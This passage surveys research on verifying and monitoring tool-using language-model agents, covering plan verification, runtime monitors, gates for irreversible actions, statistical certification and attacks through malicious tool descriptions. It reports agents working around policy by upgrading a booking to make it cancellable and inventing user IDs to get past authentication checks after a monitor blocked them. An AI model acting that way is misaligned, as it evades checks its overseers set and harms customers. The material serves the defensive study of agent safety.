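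A plan can make "progress" in this sense without reaching its goal, because it may end either in an *accepting* stage, where the task is complete, or in a *halting* stage, where it can't safely continue. All 98 rules in the evaluation have the form "for every call of this kind, ...", so a plan that halted immediately without calling anything would satisfy them all. This makes sense for a system that sometimes has to refuse a request, but the proof is therefore mainly about safety.

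### The rejected cancellation plan

The flawed cancellation plan from the first section shows how the checks work. In outline, it has these stages:

| Stage | Action | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Retrieve the reservation | The reservation data meet the lookup's postcondition |
| Check age | Compute the hours since booking | The number of hours meets its tool's postcondition |
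| Check rules | Branch at 24 hours | At most 24 hours on one branch, more than 24 on the other |
| Cancel | Cancel, then accept | The log contains one cancellation |
| Not permitted | Halt | The log contains no cancellation |

The branch at 24 hours passes the progress check because any number of hours satisfies one of the two guards. But a policy rule requires each cancellation to follow a check that returned "true" for the same reservation, meaning that the passenger has not flown. At the accepting stage, the log contains a cancellation but no such check, so the rule is false and Dafny reports an error. SOTERIA rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the language model. The refusing branch contains no cancellation, so the rule holds there.

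The plan needs both the missing call and a branch on its answer, because the check can also return "false". If the passenger has flown, the plan must refuse to cancel. Testing might not reveal a missing branch if none of the test passengers had flown, but the verifier checks the plan for both answers.

The language model has up to eight retries to repair a plan. If some rules remain unproved, SOTERIA runs the best partly verified plan and adds warnings about those rules to the agent's instructions.

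Reusable *sub-plans* make verification much more likely to succeed. These are standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation, that SOTERIA verifies in advance. A larger plan can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and the verifier needs only the sub-plan's contract. Using GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, He and colleagues compared versions with and without sub-plans.

| | Without sub-plans | With sub-plans |
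|---|---|---|
| Plans verified | 38 of 60 | 65 of 68 |
| Verified on the first attempt | 23.3% | 48.5% |
| Median number of stages | 11 | 8 |

Without sub-plans, the same rules often kept failing because the plan needed a redesign. Adding sub-plans left mostly syntax errors, which are easier for the language model to fix.

### From the plan to the run

In SOTERIA's usual mode, the agent receives the verified plan as guidance, in the form of a flowchart of the remaining steps that gets simpler as results come in. The agent can still call any tool, so proving that the plan is safe doesn't prove that the run will be safe.

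For this reason, SOTERIA also has a monitor. Before each call, it adds the proposed call to the record of the run and checks the call's precondition and the policy rules. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the agent, which can then use the flowchart to find an alternative. The check takes little time because the monitor tests the rules on only one actual run.

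A strict mode runs only fully verified plans, without the monitor, and allows only the calls that the plan permits at the current stage. If a user asks to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode may block the harmless lookup because it isn't in the plan, while the usual mode would allow it.

A monitor can block an agent's actions but can't make it act. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) encounter the same limit in *AgentLTL*, where people write temporal rules directly in terms of tool calls. A rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation can't be shown to fail until the run is over. Only two of SOTERIA's 98 rules are of this type, and both require the agent to read a file back after changing it. The verifier can make sure that every path through the plan includes this step, but this only helps if the agent follows the plan.

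### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs such as editing documents. They compared it with an agent that had no safeguards and with three existing safeguards. NeMo Guardrails asks a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against formal rules. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule. Each cell below gives SOTERIA's success rate, followed by the best alternative's.

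| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

SOTERIA had the highest success rate in every case, and He and colleagues recorded no rule violations in any of its runs. The size of its advantage is less certain because these figures come from one attempt per task. In a separate test, they ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed SOTERIA only three planning retries. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

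Some of the improvement comes from clear instructions. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 made the required change in 57% of the retail tasks that called for one, and often handed the customer to a human after collecting all the necessary information. With SOTERIA's plan, it always made the change.

On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks on its own and 18.6% with SOTERIA's safeguards, counting completions that broke a rule. Opus broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed on its own, but some of these rules, such as listing a directory before writing a file, may matter less to a user than completing the task.

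The monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so the absence of violations mainly shows that the enforcement worked. It does not show whether the rules capture the policy. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others while auditing their results.

An example from He and colleagues suggests that their published rules still allow some actions that the policy forbids. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, a workaround that they say the policy does not permit. However, the rules allow both cabin changes and the cancellation of business-class reservations. An agent that made the upgrade, looked up the reservation again and checked that the passenger had not flown would apparently satisfy every rule.

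### What did verification contribute?

To separate the effects of SOTERIA's parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks. The table gives the total rule violations and the success rate.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 violations, 44% | 27 violations, 32% |
| With verification | 10 violations, 46% | 24 violations, 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12 violations, 50% | 22 violations, 38% |
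| With the monitor as well | 0 violations, 60% | 0 violations, 62% |

Verification removed only three violations with each model. Even that could be chance, because the number of violations by an unguarded GPT-5.4-mini varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.2. The monitor removed all the remaining violations, and with Gemini it did so without changing the share of completed tasks, which stayed at 62%.

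Violations remain after verification, according to He and colleagues, because some plans run with rules still unproved and because the agent can depart from its plan. They don't report how many violations each caused, but their results for GPT-5.4-mini allow a rough estimate. With sub-plans and no monitor, the model broke rules in ten of the 50 tasks. In the sub-plan comparison, only three of 68 plans failed to verify. If the rate was similar in those 50 tasks, unverified plans can explain only a few of the ten cases, so in most of them the agent probably departed from a verified plan.

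The experiment doesn't show how much verification helps once there is a monitor, because no version combined the monitor with an unverified plan. In principle, verification can still help by finding problems before the plan runs. A monitor may block a bad call only after earlier calls have left the agent with no permitted next step, whereas a verified plan has one at every stage.

### What does "verified" cover?

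SOTERIA's proof covers every branch of a plan, provided that the tools satisfy their contracts. A fully verified plan always reaches an accepting or halting stage, and the number of steps is bounded because SOTERIA rejects plans that contain loops. A plan can also include judgements made by a language model, such as choosing suitable flights. The proof assumes that the model's answer meets a stated condition, which SOTERIA checks during the run.

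He and colleagues did not inject any tool faults in their experiments, so the results don't show how well the system handles them. Whether the proof covers a particular fault depends on the contract. It covers a bank refusing a card refund, for example, only if the refund's contract lists "declined" as a possible result.

The ban on loops rules out "retry until it succeeds", but a plan could list three attempts one after another. The plan would still need a halting stage in case the third attempt failed. Each contract describes only a single call, so it can't encode the assumption that at most two faults will occur in the whole run.

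A false report can also satisfy the contract. Suppose a tool checks whether a passenger has flown, and its contract requires only a yes-or-no answer. If the tool wrongly answers "no", the verified plan cancels a ticket that the passenger has already used. The monitor finds no violation because the rule covers only what the tool returned, not whether it was correct.

When one of the refund agent's tool calls times out in strict mode, SOTERIA passes the error to the language model, which stays at the same stage and tries again. This is safe for a lookup, but retrying a refund without checking whether the first one went through can pay the customer twice. A rule against second refunds might not prevent this even in the usual mode, because the monitor records a call only after the tool returns a result. A refund that went through just before the timeout would apparently be missing from the record.

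## What happens when a tool breaks its contract during execution?

A proof like SOTERIA's holds only if every tool meets its contract. The contract may be wrong because whoever wrote it misdescribed the tool or the policy, or the tool may break a correct contract during a run. A result that violates a postcondition shows that the tool and the contract don't match, but not which one is at fault. A temporary fault may be gone on the next call, but a wrong contract will cause problems in every run until someone corrects it.

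### Contracts that are wrong from the start

Dantas and colleagues conclude from their review that specification is the main bottleneck. Leading language models can translate English into syntactically correct temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but the formula often doesn't mean what the person intended. A model checker given such a formula may report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan.

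The review's figures for how often translations have the right meaning come from a single benchmark, *Planetarium*. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked language models to translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, then checked whether each translation was equivalent to the correct one. GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases and were solvable in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A planner could therefore have found a valid plan for the wrong task in about 70% of cases. The best fine-tuned model got 34.2% right.

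These numbers are probably a poor guide to tool contracts today. The models date from 2024, and the problems came from three simple domains (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles). In many of the errors, the model added object types that the domain didn't use. The models also received the preconditions and effects of every action and had to write only the starting state and the goal, so the benchmark didn't test whether they could write a contract. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the figures as "Very Low", which means further studies would probably find substantially different figures.

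In the refund task, suppose a language model translates "refund exactly once" as F(*n* ≥ 1), which leaves out the upper limit. A verifier would then approve a plan that responds to an ambiguous error by also making a bank transfer. Checks during the run wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both payment tools may do what their contracts say. To reduce such errors, Dantas and colleagues describe asking the user about ambiguous requirements and splitting complicated requirements into simpler ones, but neither method guarantees a correct translation.

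### What a postcondition check can detect

If the contract is right, the system can check each result against the postcondition before the agent uses it. For a refund, the postcondition might require a confirmation ID and a reported amount equal to the amount requested. The check would catch a reply with no ID, or a reply of "Refunded $4" when the agent asked for $40.

Checking the reply against a postcondition wouldn't catch a tool that returns "Refunded $40" with a well-formed ID when no money has moved. A stricter postcondition on the reply can't help, because a working tool could have returned exactly the same reply, and any condition that rejects the false report would also reject the true one. To tell them apart, the system needs evidence from outside the reply, such as the ledger.

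Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, use this kind of independent evidence for a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a Moon base. Their system never relies on a controller's own message that it has finished. To decide whether the rover has picked something up, for example, it checks how far the gripper has closed, whether the arm has risen at least 5 cm, and how the camera image has moved. It then classes each intended effect as verified, refuted or unverified. An effect is unverified when the measurements are inconclusive, such as when an object's destination is out of the camera's view.

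In tests, only 0.26% of the verified and refuted judgments were wrong. The tradeoff was that the system reached a conclusion in only 68% of its judgments about picks and 41% of those about removing a module. A refund agent could use its ledger in the same way. A recorded refund would verify the payment and a recorded rejection would refute it, but an empty record would leave it unverified for as long as a refund might still be pending.

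### Abort, retry, repair, replan or hold

Aborting the run, as SOTERIA does, makes sense if the breach suggests the whole model is unreliable, but stopping at an arbitrary point can do harm. For example, an agent might have cancelled a customer's flight but not yet booked the replacement. Retrying could finish the task but may duplicate an action that has already taken effect.

A *plan repair* algorithm changes only part of the plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work found repair could produce a new plan faster than planning from scratch, and with fewer changes. The paper compares three repair algorithms for *hierarchical* plans, which a planner builds by breaking each task into smaller ones using a library of methods, and proves that the three solve different versions of the repair problem.

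In their example, a task consists of steps *a*, *b* and *c*, and after *b* the agent finds that it can no longer perform *c*. The library contains another method for the same task, with steps *a*′, *b*′ and *c*′. Two of the algorithms, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, can restart the task with this method, so the agent performs *a*, *b*, *a*′, *b*′, *c*′ in all. The third, Rewrite, rejects that sequence because no method in the library produces it.

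The difference matters if *a* is a card refund and *a*′ is a bank transfer. Restarting the task would pay the customer twice, unless the agent knows the true state and the transfer has a precondition that the customer has not yet been paid. Rewrite would avoid the double payment, but it would also reject a harmless restart.

An agent can also *replan from the observed state*, discarding the rest of the old plan and making a new one from its current state. This is more flexible than repair, but it depends on the observation being correct. If the ledger wrongly lists the customer as unpaid, the new plan will include another refund.

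Finally, the agent can *hold* by stopping in a state where waiting does no further harm and asking for help. Unlike an abort, a hold requires the agent to reach such a state first. The flight agent might need to book a replacement before it could hold.

Simply blocking a bad call and letting the language model continue may not work well. In a study of customer-service tasks by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents often invented user IDs to get past the authentication checks. The study used two open-weight models and nobody has replicated it, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

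Agent-C, covered in the same review, had a more promising result. It constrains the model as it writes each call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Agent-C replaces one action at a time, and Dantas and colleagues found no system that responds to a violation by generating a whole new section of the plan that satisfies the rules.

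### Why replanning can't rescue every run

Replanning can't help if an earlier action has led to a dead end, however good the planner is. In the refund task, once *n* = 2 and no tool can take the money back, the planner will correctly report that "exactly one refund" is impossible.

The usual way to replan makes this more likely. *FF-Replan*, a well-known method, plans as if each action had a single outcome and makes a new plan when something else happens, so it doesn't compare the consequences of different actions failing. If a card refund might go through twice and a bank transfer can fail only harmlessly, nothing in the method favors the transfer. A guarantee would require every possible outcome of every action to leave the goal reachable. The strong cyclic planner checks this before the agent starts.

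Language-model agents can reduce the risk by considering several plans before they act. Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, study environments where a single mistake is often irreversible, and blame failures on poor planning and on randomness in how the model chooses its actions. *TAPE* tackles both problems in four steps:

1. The language model proposes several plans.
2. The system merges them into one graph, and an external solver looks for a feasible path through it.
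3. During execution, the system restricts what the model can write, so that random variation is less likely to take it off the path.
4. If the environment's response differs from the expected state, the system plans again.

Merging helps because it can join a good first half of one plan to a good second half of another. On the harder versions of four benchmarks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the method raised success rates by 21.0 percentage points on average. But the language model still proposes the plans that make up the graph. If every plan omits the same dangerous outcome, the solver can choose a path that leads to it, and replanning afterwards will be too late.

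### A stricter rule for irreversible actions

Huang and colleagues deal with dead ends by requiring more evidence before irreversible actions than before others. They call an action irreversible if the rover can't return to the earlier state using its reversible actions, even if those work. The rover has two such actions: removing a module from a unit that still has power, which permanently damages the connector, and handing over cargo at its destination, where the cargo locks into place.

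The system records every fact about the base as true, false or undecided. It changes these entries only on the basis of measurements, and never because the planner or the inventory says so. It then applies a simple rule:

- A reversible action may go ahead if none of its preconditions is known to be false.
- An irreversible action may go ahead only if all of its preconditions are known to be true.

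The rover can therefore try to pick up a spare part where the inventory lists it, since a mistake only wastes time. If the attempt fails, the system measures the doubtful facts before relying on them again. Before an irreversible action, it looks for the set of measurements that uses the fewest resources while settling every undecided precondition. Permission from Earth is also a precondition, and the system can observe it only by sending a request. This takes 308.5 seconds and must start early enough for the reply to arrive before Earth sets.

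Huang and colleagues prove three theorems about this system.

The safety guarantee is that the rover never performs an irreversible action whose precondition is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof shows by induction that everything the system has recorded as true or false is recorded correctly. It assumes that actions change only the facts listed as their effects, and that all measurements and conclusive judgments are correct. Some facts, such as whether a unit has power, may change on their own, but the system must read them immediately before each action.

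**Cost.** Let *U* be the set of undecided preconditions. The system chooses measurements σ₁, …, σₘ that together cover *U*, each starting before its deadline, so as to minimise

*c*(σ₁) + … + *c*(σₘ),

where *c* is the time each one takes. No policy that acts on the same recorded knowledge and is equally safe can spend less, unless some ordinary action would settle one of the facts as a side effect. If no set of measurements can meet the deadlines, the rover holds. Provided that every fact other than a permission has some measurement without a deadline, this is a *certified hold*, meaning that no such policy could safely perform the blocked action during the rest of the mission.

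**Completion.** With probability 1, the run ends either with the goal verified or in a certified hold. This requires a planner that always finds a suitable plan if there is one, and actions that have a positive chance of working and of giving clear evidence each time. It also requires that such a plan exists at every point before the end. This last condition assumes there are no dead ends, so the theorem doesn't prove that the rover will avoid them.

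### What the trials found

Huang and colleagues tested the rule against FF-Replan's rule and a more cautious one from a system called the K-replanner. They ran 21,000 simulated trials per rule, all with correct observations. In some trials every inventory entry was false, and in others they tampered with every plan that contained an irreversible action. The table also gives median mission times from 27 more detailed runs per rule, in which a language model controlled a rover in a physics simulator.

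| Rule | Reversible action needs preconditions | Irreversible action needs preconditions | Trials with a hazardous action | Median mission time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | Not known false | Not known false | About 7% | 801 s |
| K-replanner | Known true | Known true | 0 | 1,098 s |
| Huang and colleagues | Not known false | Known true | 0 | 991 s |

A "hazardous action" here is an irreversible action with a false precondition. FF-Replan's hazardous-action rate stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% however often the researchers tampered with its plans, and fell to 4.5% when every inventory entry was false. The tampering caused none of the false preconditions. Nearly all of them were facts that the system had never checked or had only inconclusive evidence for, and FF-Replan's rule accepts such facts.

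The first theorem predicts both zeros, because the simulation is designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The zeros are evidence that the software follows the rule, but not that the assumptions hold on a real rover.

The K-replanner's rule was equally safe but could leave the rover stuck. The rover needs an empty gripper to read the label that identifies an item. If it was holding something, it had to put that down first, but the rule allowed this only if the rover knew that the spot was free, and it might have needed to read a label to find that out. The new rule lets the rover try, because putting something down is reversible.

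The physics simulator was a harder test because the planner was a real language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In 58 runs under the new rule, the model proposed 19 irreversible actions with an undecided precondition, and the researchers inserted four more. The system withheld all 23. Under FF-Replan's rule, the rover carried out all 21 such actions in 36 runs, and eight of them were hazardous. In six of the eight, the rover handed over cargo at a place already occupied, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't retrieve it.

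The new rule didn't prevent every dead end. Of its 58 runs, 48 succeeded and four ended in certified holds. In another five, an item came to rest away from any support, and the rover couldn't pick it up again. Picking up and putting down both count as reversible because the definition considers only what an action does when it works. To rule out dead ends, a designer would have to classify each action by its worst possible outcome. Many more actions would then need verified preconditions, but these wouldn't stop the rover from dropping something.

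### When the observations are wrong

Huang and colleagues also ran trials in which each observation had a fixed chance of being false. The new rule still led to no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. Hazardous actions occurred in two of 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5%, and in four of 1,000 at 10%. Most false observations did no damage because an error can lead to a hazardous action only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action.

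In the physics simulator, 0.72% of observations were false, well below the rates at which hazards appeared. The error rate was 0.57% for label readings and 4.69% for readings of what the gripper held, although the second figure comes from only 64 readings.

Errors in the trials were independent, so a second measurement would usually correct a false first one. Real errors may have a common cause, such as a shadow that produces the same camera error every time. Huang and colleagues list correlated camera failures as future work. Similarly, a refund agent that checks a ledger an hour out of date can get the same wrong answer when it checks again.

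The refund task can also violate the assumption that facts change only when the agent acts. Suppose the first refund times out but is still being processed. The agent reads the ledger, correctly sees that the customer hasn't been paid, and issues another refund. Both refunds then go through, and the customer receives $80, even though every observation was true when the agent made it. To use the rule safely, the designer would have to add a precondition that no earlier refund is pending, and the agent would need a reliable way to check it. Without one, the agent would have to hold.

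### What can a gate enforce?

The rule for irreversible actions works as a *gate*, a program that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies any such gate can enforce. The gate uses the effects of the run so far and the next proposed action to decide whether to allow, block or replace that action. It must decide beforehand because the action's effect may be irreversible.

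Ray requires a gate to be both *sound* and *transparent*. A gate is sound if no run can violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. Transparency means that the gate never blocks or changes anything in a run that would have complied without it, which rules out a gate that blocks every action.

The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about the situation. Under that assumption, a gate can enforce a policy that permits at least one run exactly when two conditions hold:

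1. The policy is a safety property, so every violation happens at a definite moment.
2. The gate can recognise, from the run so far, whether a violation has already happened.

In Ray's main version of the theorem, the gate's memory consists of a finite set of modes, some stored values and counters. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient satisfies both conditions because the gate only has to keep a running total for each recipient each day and block any transfer that would exceed the limit.

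The first condition is necessary because a transparent gate can't enforce a policy that isn't a safety property. Some infinite run violates such a policy even though, at every point, it could still have continued and complied. The gate has to allow each step because the run may still comply, so it allows the whole run.

Ray's example is the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows a payment, it can't undo it when no confirmation comes. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have paid and then confirmed. An *edit automaton*, a more powerful kind of monitor, could hold the payment until the agent issued the confirmation and then release both. A gate that must allow or block each action before the next one arrives can't do this.

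A gate can enforce a related safety property, "after a payment, do nothing else until it is confirmed", by blocking every other action. But an agent that never tries to confirm the payment doesn't violate this rule, so the payment may stay unconfirmed forever. Guaranteeing confirmation requires an agent that will make the call and a tool that will eventually carry it out.

Huang and colleagues' theorems follow the same division. The safety theorem holds for any planner because a gate can enforce it by withholding actions, while the completion theorem needs a capable planner and actions that sometimes work. Their gate isn't transparent, though, because it needs measurements to check whether an action's preconditions hold. Of the 21 unverified actions the rover carried out under FF-Replan's rule, 13 had true preconditions, and the stricter rule would have withheld those too until their preconditions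 were checked.

No amount of checking can answer some questions reliably. For example, one of Ray's policies forbids sending personal data to anyone not on an approved list. The gate can look up the recipient, but it needs a fallible judge, such as a language model, to decide whether the text contains personal data. For such cases, Ray offers a statistical guarantee instead.

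## What can be certified by testing?

When no proof is available, for example because a language model has to judge whether an email contains personal data, testers can still run the system many times, count the failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could be. The fault-injection benchmarks already produce such counts, though mostly to compare averages.

### From a count to a bound

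Suppose each run either meets the specification or fails, the runs are independent, and every run has the same unknown probability *p* of failing. The probability of at most *c* failures in *n* runs is then

Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *c*. The fault-budget calculation used the same kind of sum with a known *p*. Here the testers know *c* and want to learn about *p*.

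The sum gets smaller as *p* rises, because an unreliable agent rarely has a good series of runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the sum equals a small number α, such as 0.05. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a result this good would be less than α. Clopper and Pearson published this bound in 1934. It is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation that works only for large samples.

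With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α gives

*p* = 1 − ⁿ√α.

For 300 runs and α = 0.05, this is 0.0099. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below 1%.

| Failures in 300 runs | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% |

If *n* runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes nearly 30,000.

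The 95% refers to the method, which gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of test series, so it no longer holds if testers repeat the series until one is clean. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 runs in a row. If its developers test it in up to 20 separate series and report only the first clean one, their chance of having a clean series to report rises to 63%.

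Like the averages from fault injection, the bound applies only to runs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If a payment provider has outages on some days and the testers make all 300 runs on an afternoon without an outage, they have observed the agent 300 times but the provider's condition only once. Even with proper sampling, 74% of 300-run test series will miss a fault that occurs in one run in a thousand. This is consistent with the bound, because 0.1% is less than 1%.

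### Plans that start from uncertain conditions

The same method can measure a plan's chance of reaching its goal when the world differs slightly from the planner's model. In *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues (2025) draw many starting states from historical data or a model of the noise, simulate the plan from each, and count the successes.

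Their interval is Bayesian and starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After *S* successes in *N* runs, the success rate has a Beta distribution with parameters *S* + 1 and *N* − *S* + 1, and the interval comes from its quantiles. In practice the result differs little from the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 300 successes in 300 runs, the Bayesian interval puts the failure rate below 0.990%, compared with 0.994% for Clopper–Pearson.

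In a toy example, a car has to drive about 100 units along a straight road and come almost to a stop. One plan takes 25 time units and another takes 17. The planner has no exact values for the strength of the car's acceleration or drag. The table shows the 95% intervals for each plan's success rate, from samples of 1,000.

| Error in acceleration and drag | Slow plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 99–100% | 54–60% |
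| Up to 5% | 18–22% | 9–12% |
| Up to 10% | 8–12% | 4–7% |

Both plans are valid, so a validator can't distinguish between them. The slow plan is more robust because it mostly keeps the car below the speed at which drag sets in, so an error in the drag matters less.

Percassi and colleagues limit certification by testing to plans whose actions can be executed whatever the uncertain values are, so the tests check only whether the plan reaches the goal. A plan that refunds a card does not qualify if the agent is unsure whether the card is open, because the refund call requires an open card. They also assume that each uncertain quantity keeps one value throughout a run, whereas a tool may fail once and then work.

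Many goals in the physical world allow near misses, so Percassi and colleagues also ask how large a tolerance *B* must be for a plan to finish within *B* of its goal in, say, 90% of cases. They tested traffic-light plans for a main road in Yorkshire on 90 rush-hour scenarios from sensor data. The plans usually needed a tolerance of around 5% based on the observed success rates, but about 20% based on the lower end of the confidence interval. The small sample probably explains at least part of this gap. For a robot arm with 1,000 simulated starting positions, the two estimates nearly agreed.

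### Choosing a tool under attack

Sampling can include an attacker if someone writes a program to simulate one. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) does this for one step of an agent's work, choosing a tool. When an agent has hundreds of tools, a search program called a *retriever* first finds the ten whose descriptions best match the request, and the language model chooses one of them. In an open registry, where anybody can publish a tool, an attacker can write descriptions that get their tools retrieved and chosen.

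The method is called LLMCert-T, and earlier versions called it ToolCert and CATS. Each trial goes as follows:

1. Draw a user's request at random. The agent has a pool of 300 genuine tools.
2. A second language model, playing the attacker, adds five tools. They have names, descriptions and parameters but no working code. Depending on the test, a program may also copy a genuine tool's parameters, replace letters with Cyrillic lookalikes, or attach labels such as "v2" and "[official]".
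3. The retriever and the agent make their choice.
4. The attacker sees which tool the agent chose and replaces its five tools with new ones that should be more persuasive.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to ten rounds. The trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses a suitable tool every time.

The rounds within a trial depend on one another, but each trial starts afresh, so a whole trial can count as one success or failure in the binomial bound. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each test and calculated an upper bound on the success rate. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B.

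| What the attacker's tools do | 95% upper bound on success |
|---|---|
| Look more authoritative but don't do the job | 20% |
| Crowd out suitable tools with near-copies | 20% |
| Ask for administrator privileges | 65% |
| Contain warnings that make the agent refuse | 73% |
| Serve a related but different request | 75% |

Without an attacker, the four models tested chose a suitable tool between 71% and 77% of the time. These figures aren't quite comparable with the results under attack, because they measure one choice, while the attacked agents had to make ten correct choices in a row. After a single round, the bounds for the first two attacks were 50% and 55%, which is still a large drop. Repetition alone can't explain the fall to 20%, since agents facing the last attack in the table also had to make ten correct choices.

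The near-copies worked partly by pushing suitable tools out of the retriever's list, and by the tenth round none were left in 89% of trials. But when the researchers forced a correct tool onto the list in the authority test, the bound rose only to 43%. None of five existing defences raised the bound above 30% in that test or above 45% against near-copies.

All four models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence of how the leading models would do. The success rates also depend on another language model, which judged whether each chosen tool was suitable. Its judgments matched people's in 93% of 200 audited cases.

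### Why the direction of the bound matters

In the authority test, the agent succeeded in about 180 of the 1,000 trials. This count gives a lower bound of about 16% and an upper bound of 20% on its success rate. *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, the CATS version of the work, reports lower bounds, which it describes as a formal measure of worst-case performance. These bounds fell close to zero under the strongest attacks.

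That claim is too strong. A lower bound on success holds for the attack process that the researchers sampled, and a better attacker may do more damage. In the later version, for example, the upper bound in the authority test was 37% when the attacker revised its tools without learning what the agent had chosen, so the agent probably succeeded in about a third of trials. A tester could have used those trials to certify a success rate of at least 30% or so, which would have held for that attacker but not for the one that received feedback.

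An upper bound on the agent's success rate against the sampled attacker also holds in the worst case, because the worst possible attacker does at least as much harm. If the agent succeeds at most 20% of the time against the sampled attacker, it succeeds at most 20% of the time against the worst one. But an upper bound can only show that an agent is unreliable. Approving an agent requires a lower bound, which in turn requires a reason to believe that real attackers are no stronger than the sampled one.

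Even a high lower bound would certify only the choice of tool. In the refund task, an agent that calls the card refund twice has chosen a suitable tool both times, so the bound would not rule out this error. Yeon and colleagues present the single choice of tool as a building block for analysing longer tasks. Such an analysis would also have to cover the arguments of each call, its effects and what the agent does next.

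### Setting a threshold from past violations

The methods so far measure an agent as it is. Statistics can also help set up a gate that meets a target. In Ray's version, a language model judge gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the action if its score is at or above a threshold θ. A *miss* is a violation that scores below θ and so gets through.

*Conformal calibration* chooses θ from the scores of *n* past violations, aiming to keep the chance of missing a new violation at or below τ.

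1. Calculate *m* = (*n* + 1) · τ, rounded down.
2. Set θ to the *m*-th lowest of the *n* scores.
3. If *m* = 0, block everything.

With 99 past violations and τ = 5%, *m* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new violation gets through only if its score is among the five lowest of all 100.

The guarantee requires the old and new scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although they aren't independent. If the scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks (ignoring ties), and its chance of being among the lowest *m* is *m*/(*n* + 1), which is at most τ. This argument doesn't require a good judge, but a bad one gives many violations low scores, which lowers the threshold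 and makes the gate block more harmless actions.

A run of *H* steps gives a violation up to *H* chances to get through. Ray sets τ = δ/*H*, where δ is the acceptable chance of an unsafe run. The chance that at least one step lets a violation through is no more than the sum of the chances for the separate steps, so

P(unsafe run) ≤ *H* · δ/*H* = δ.

This holds even if the steps depend on one another. In Ray's simulation of 20-step runs that satisfied the assumptions, 4.9% of them were unsafe, against a target of δ = 5%.

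Splitting δ between the steps requires more data. For ten steps and δ = 5%, each step may miss only 0.5% of violations, and *m* is zero unless there are at least 199 past violations. Ray's alternative is to calibrate on whole runs, using the lowest score of any violation in each. For the same δ, 19 recorded runs are enough however long the runs are, but the complete runs must be exchangeable with future ones.

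The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 past violations and τ = 5%, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. If scores are independent, about one calibration set in seven gives a threshold that misses more than 10% of new violations, while others miss less than 5%. By contrast, the binomial bound has a stated confidence for the particular agent tested.

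### How much harmless work does the gate block?

Ray calibrated 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide malicious instructions in data that the agent reads. The judges scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 malicious goals without seeing the surrounding conversation. At δ = 0.05 and a single step, all 23 judges reached the target only by blocking everything.

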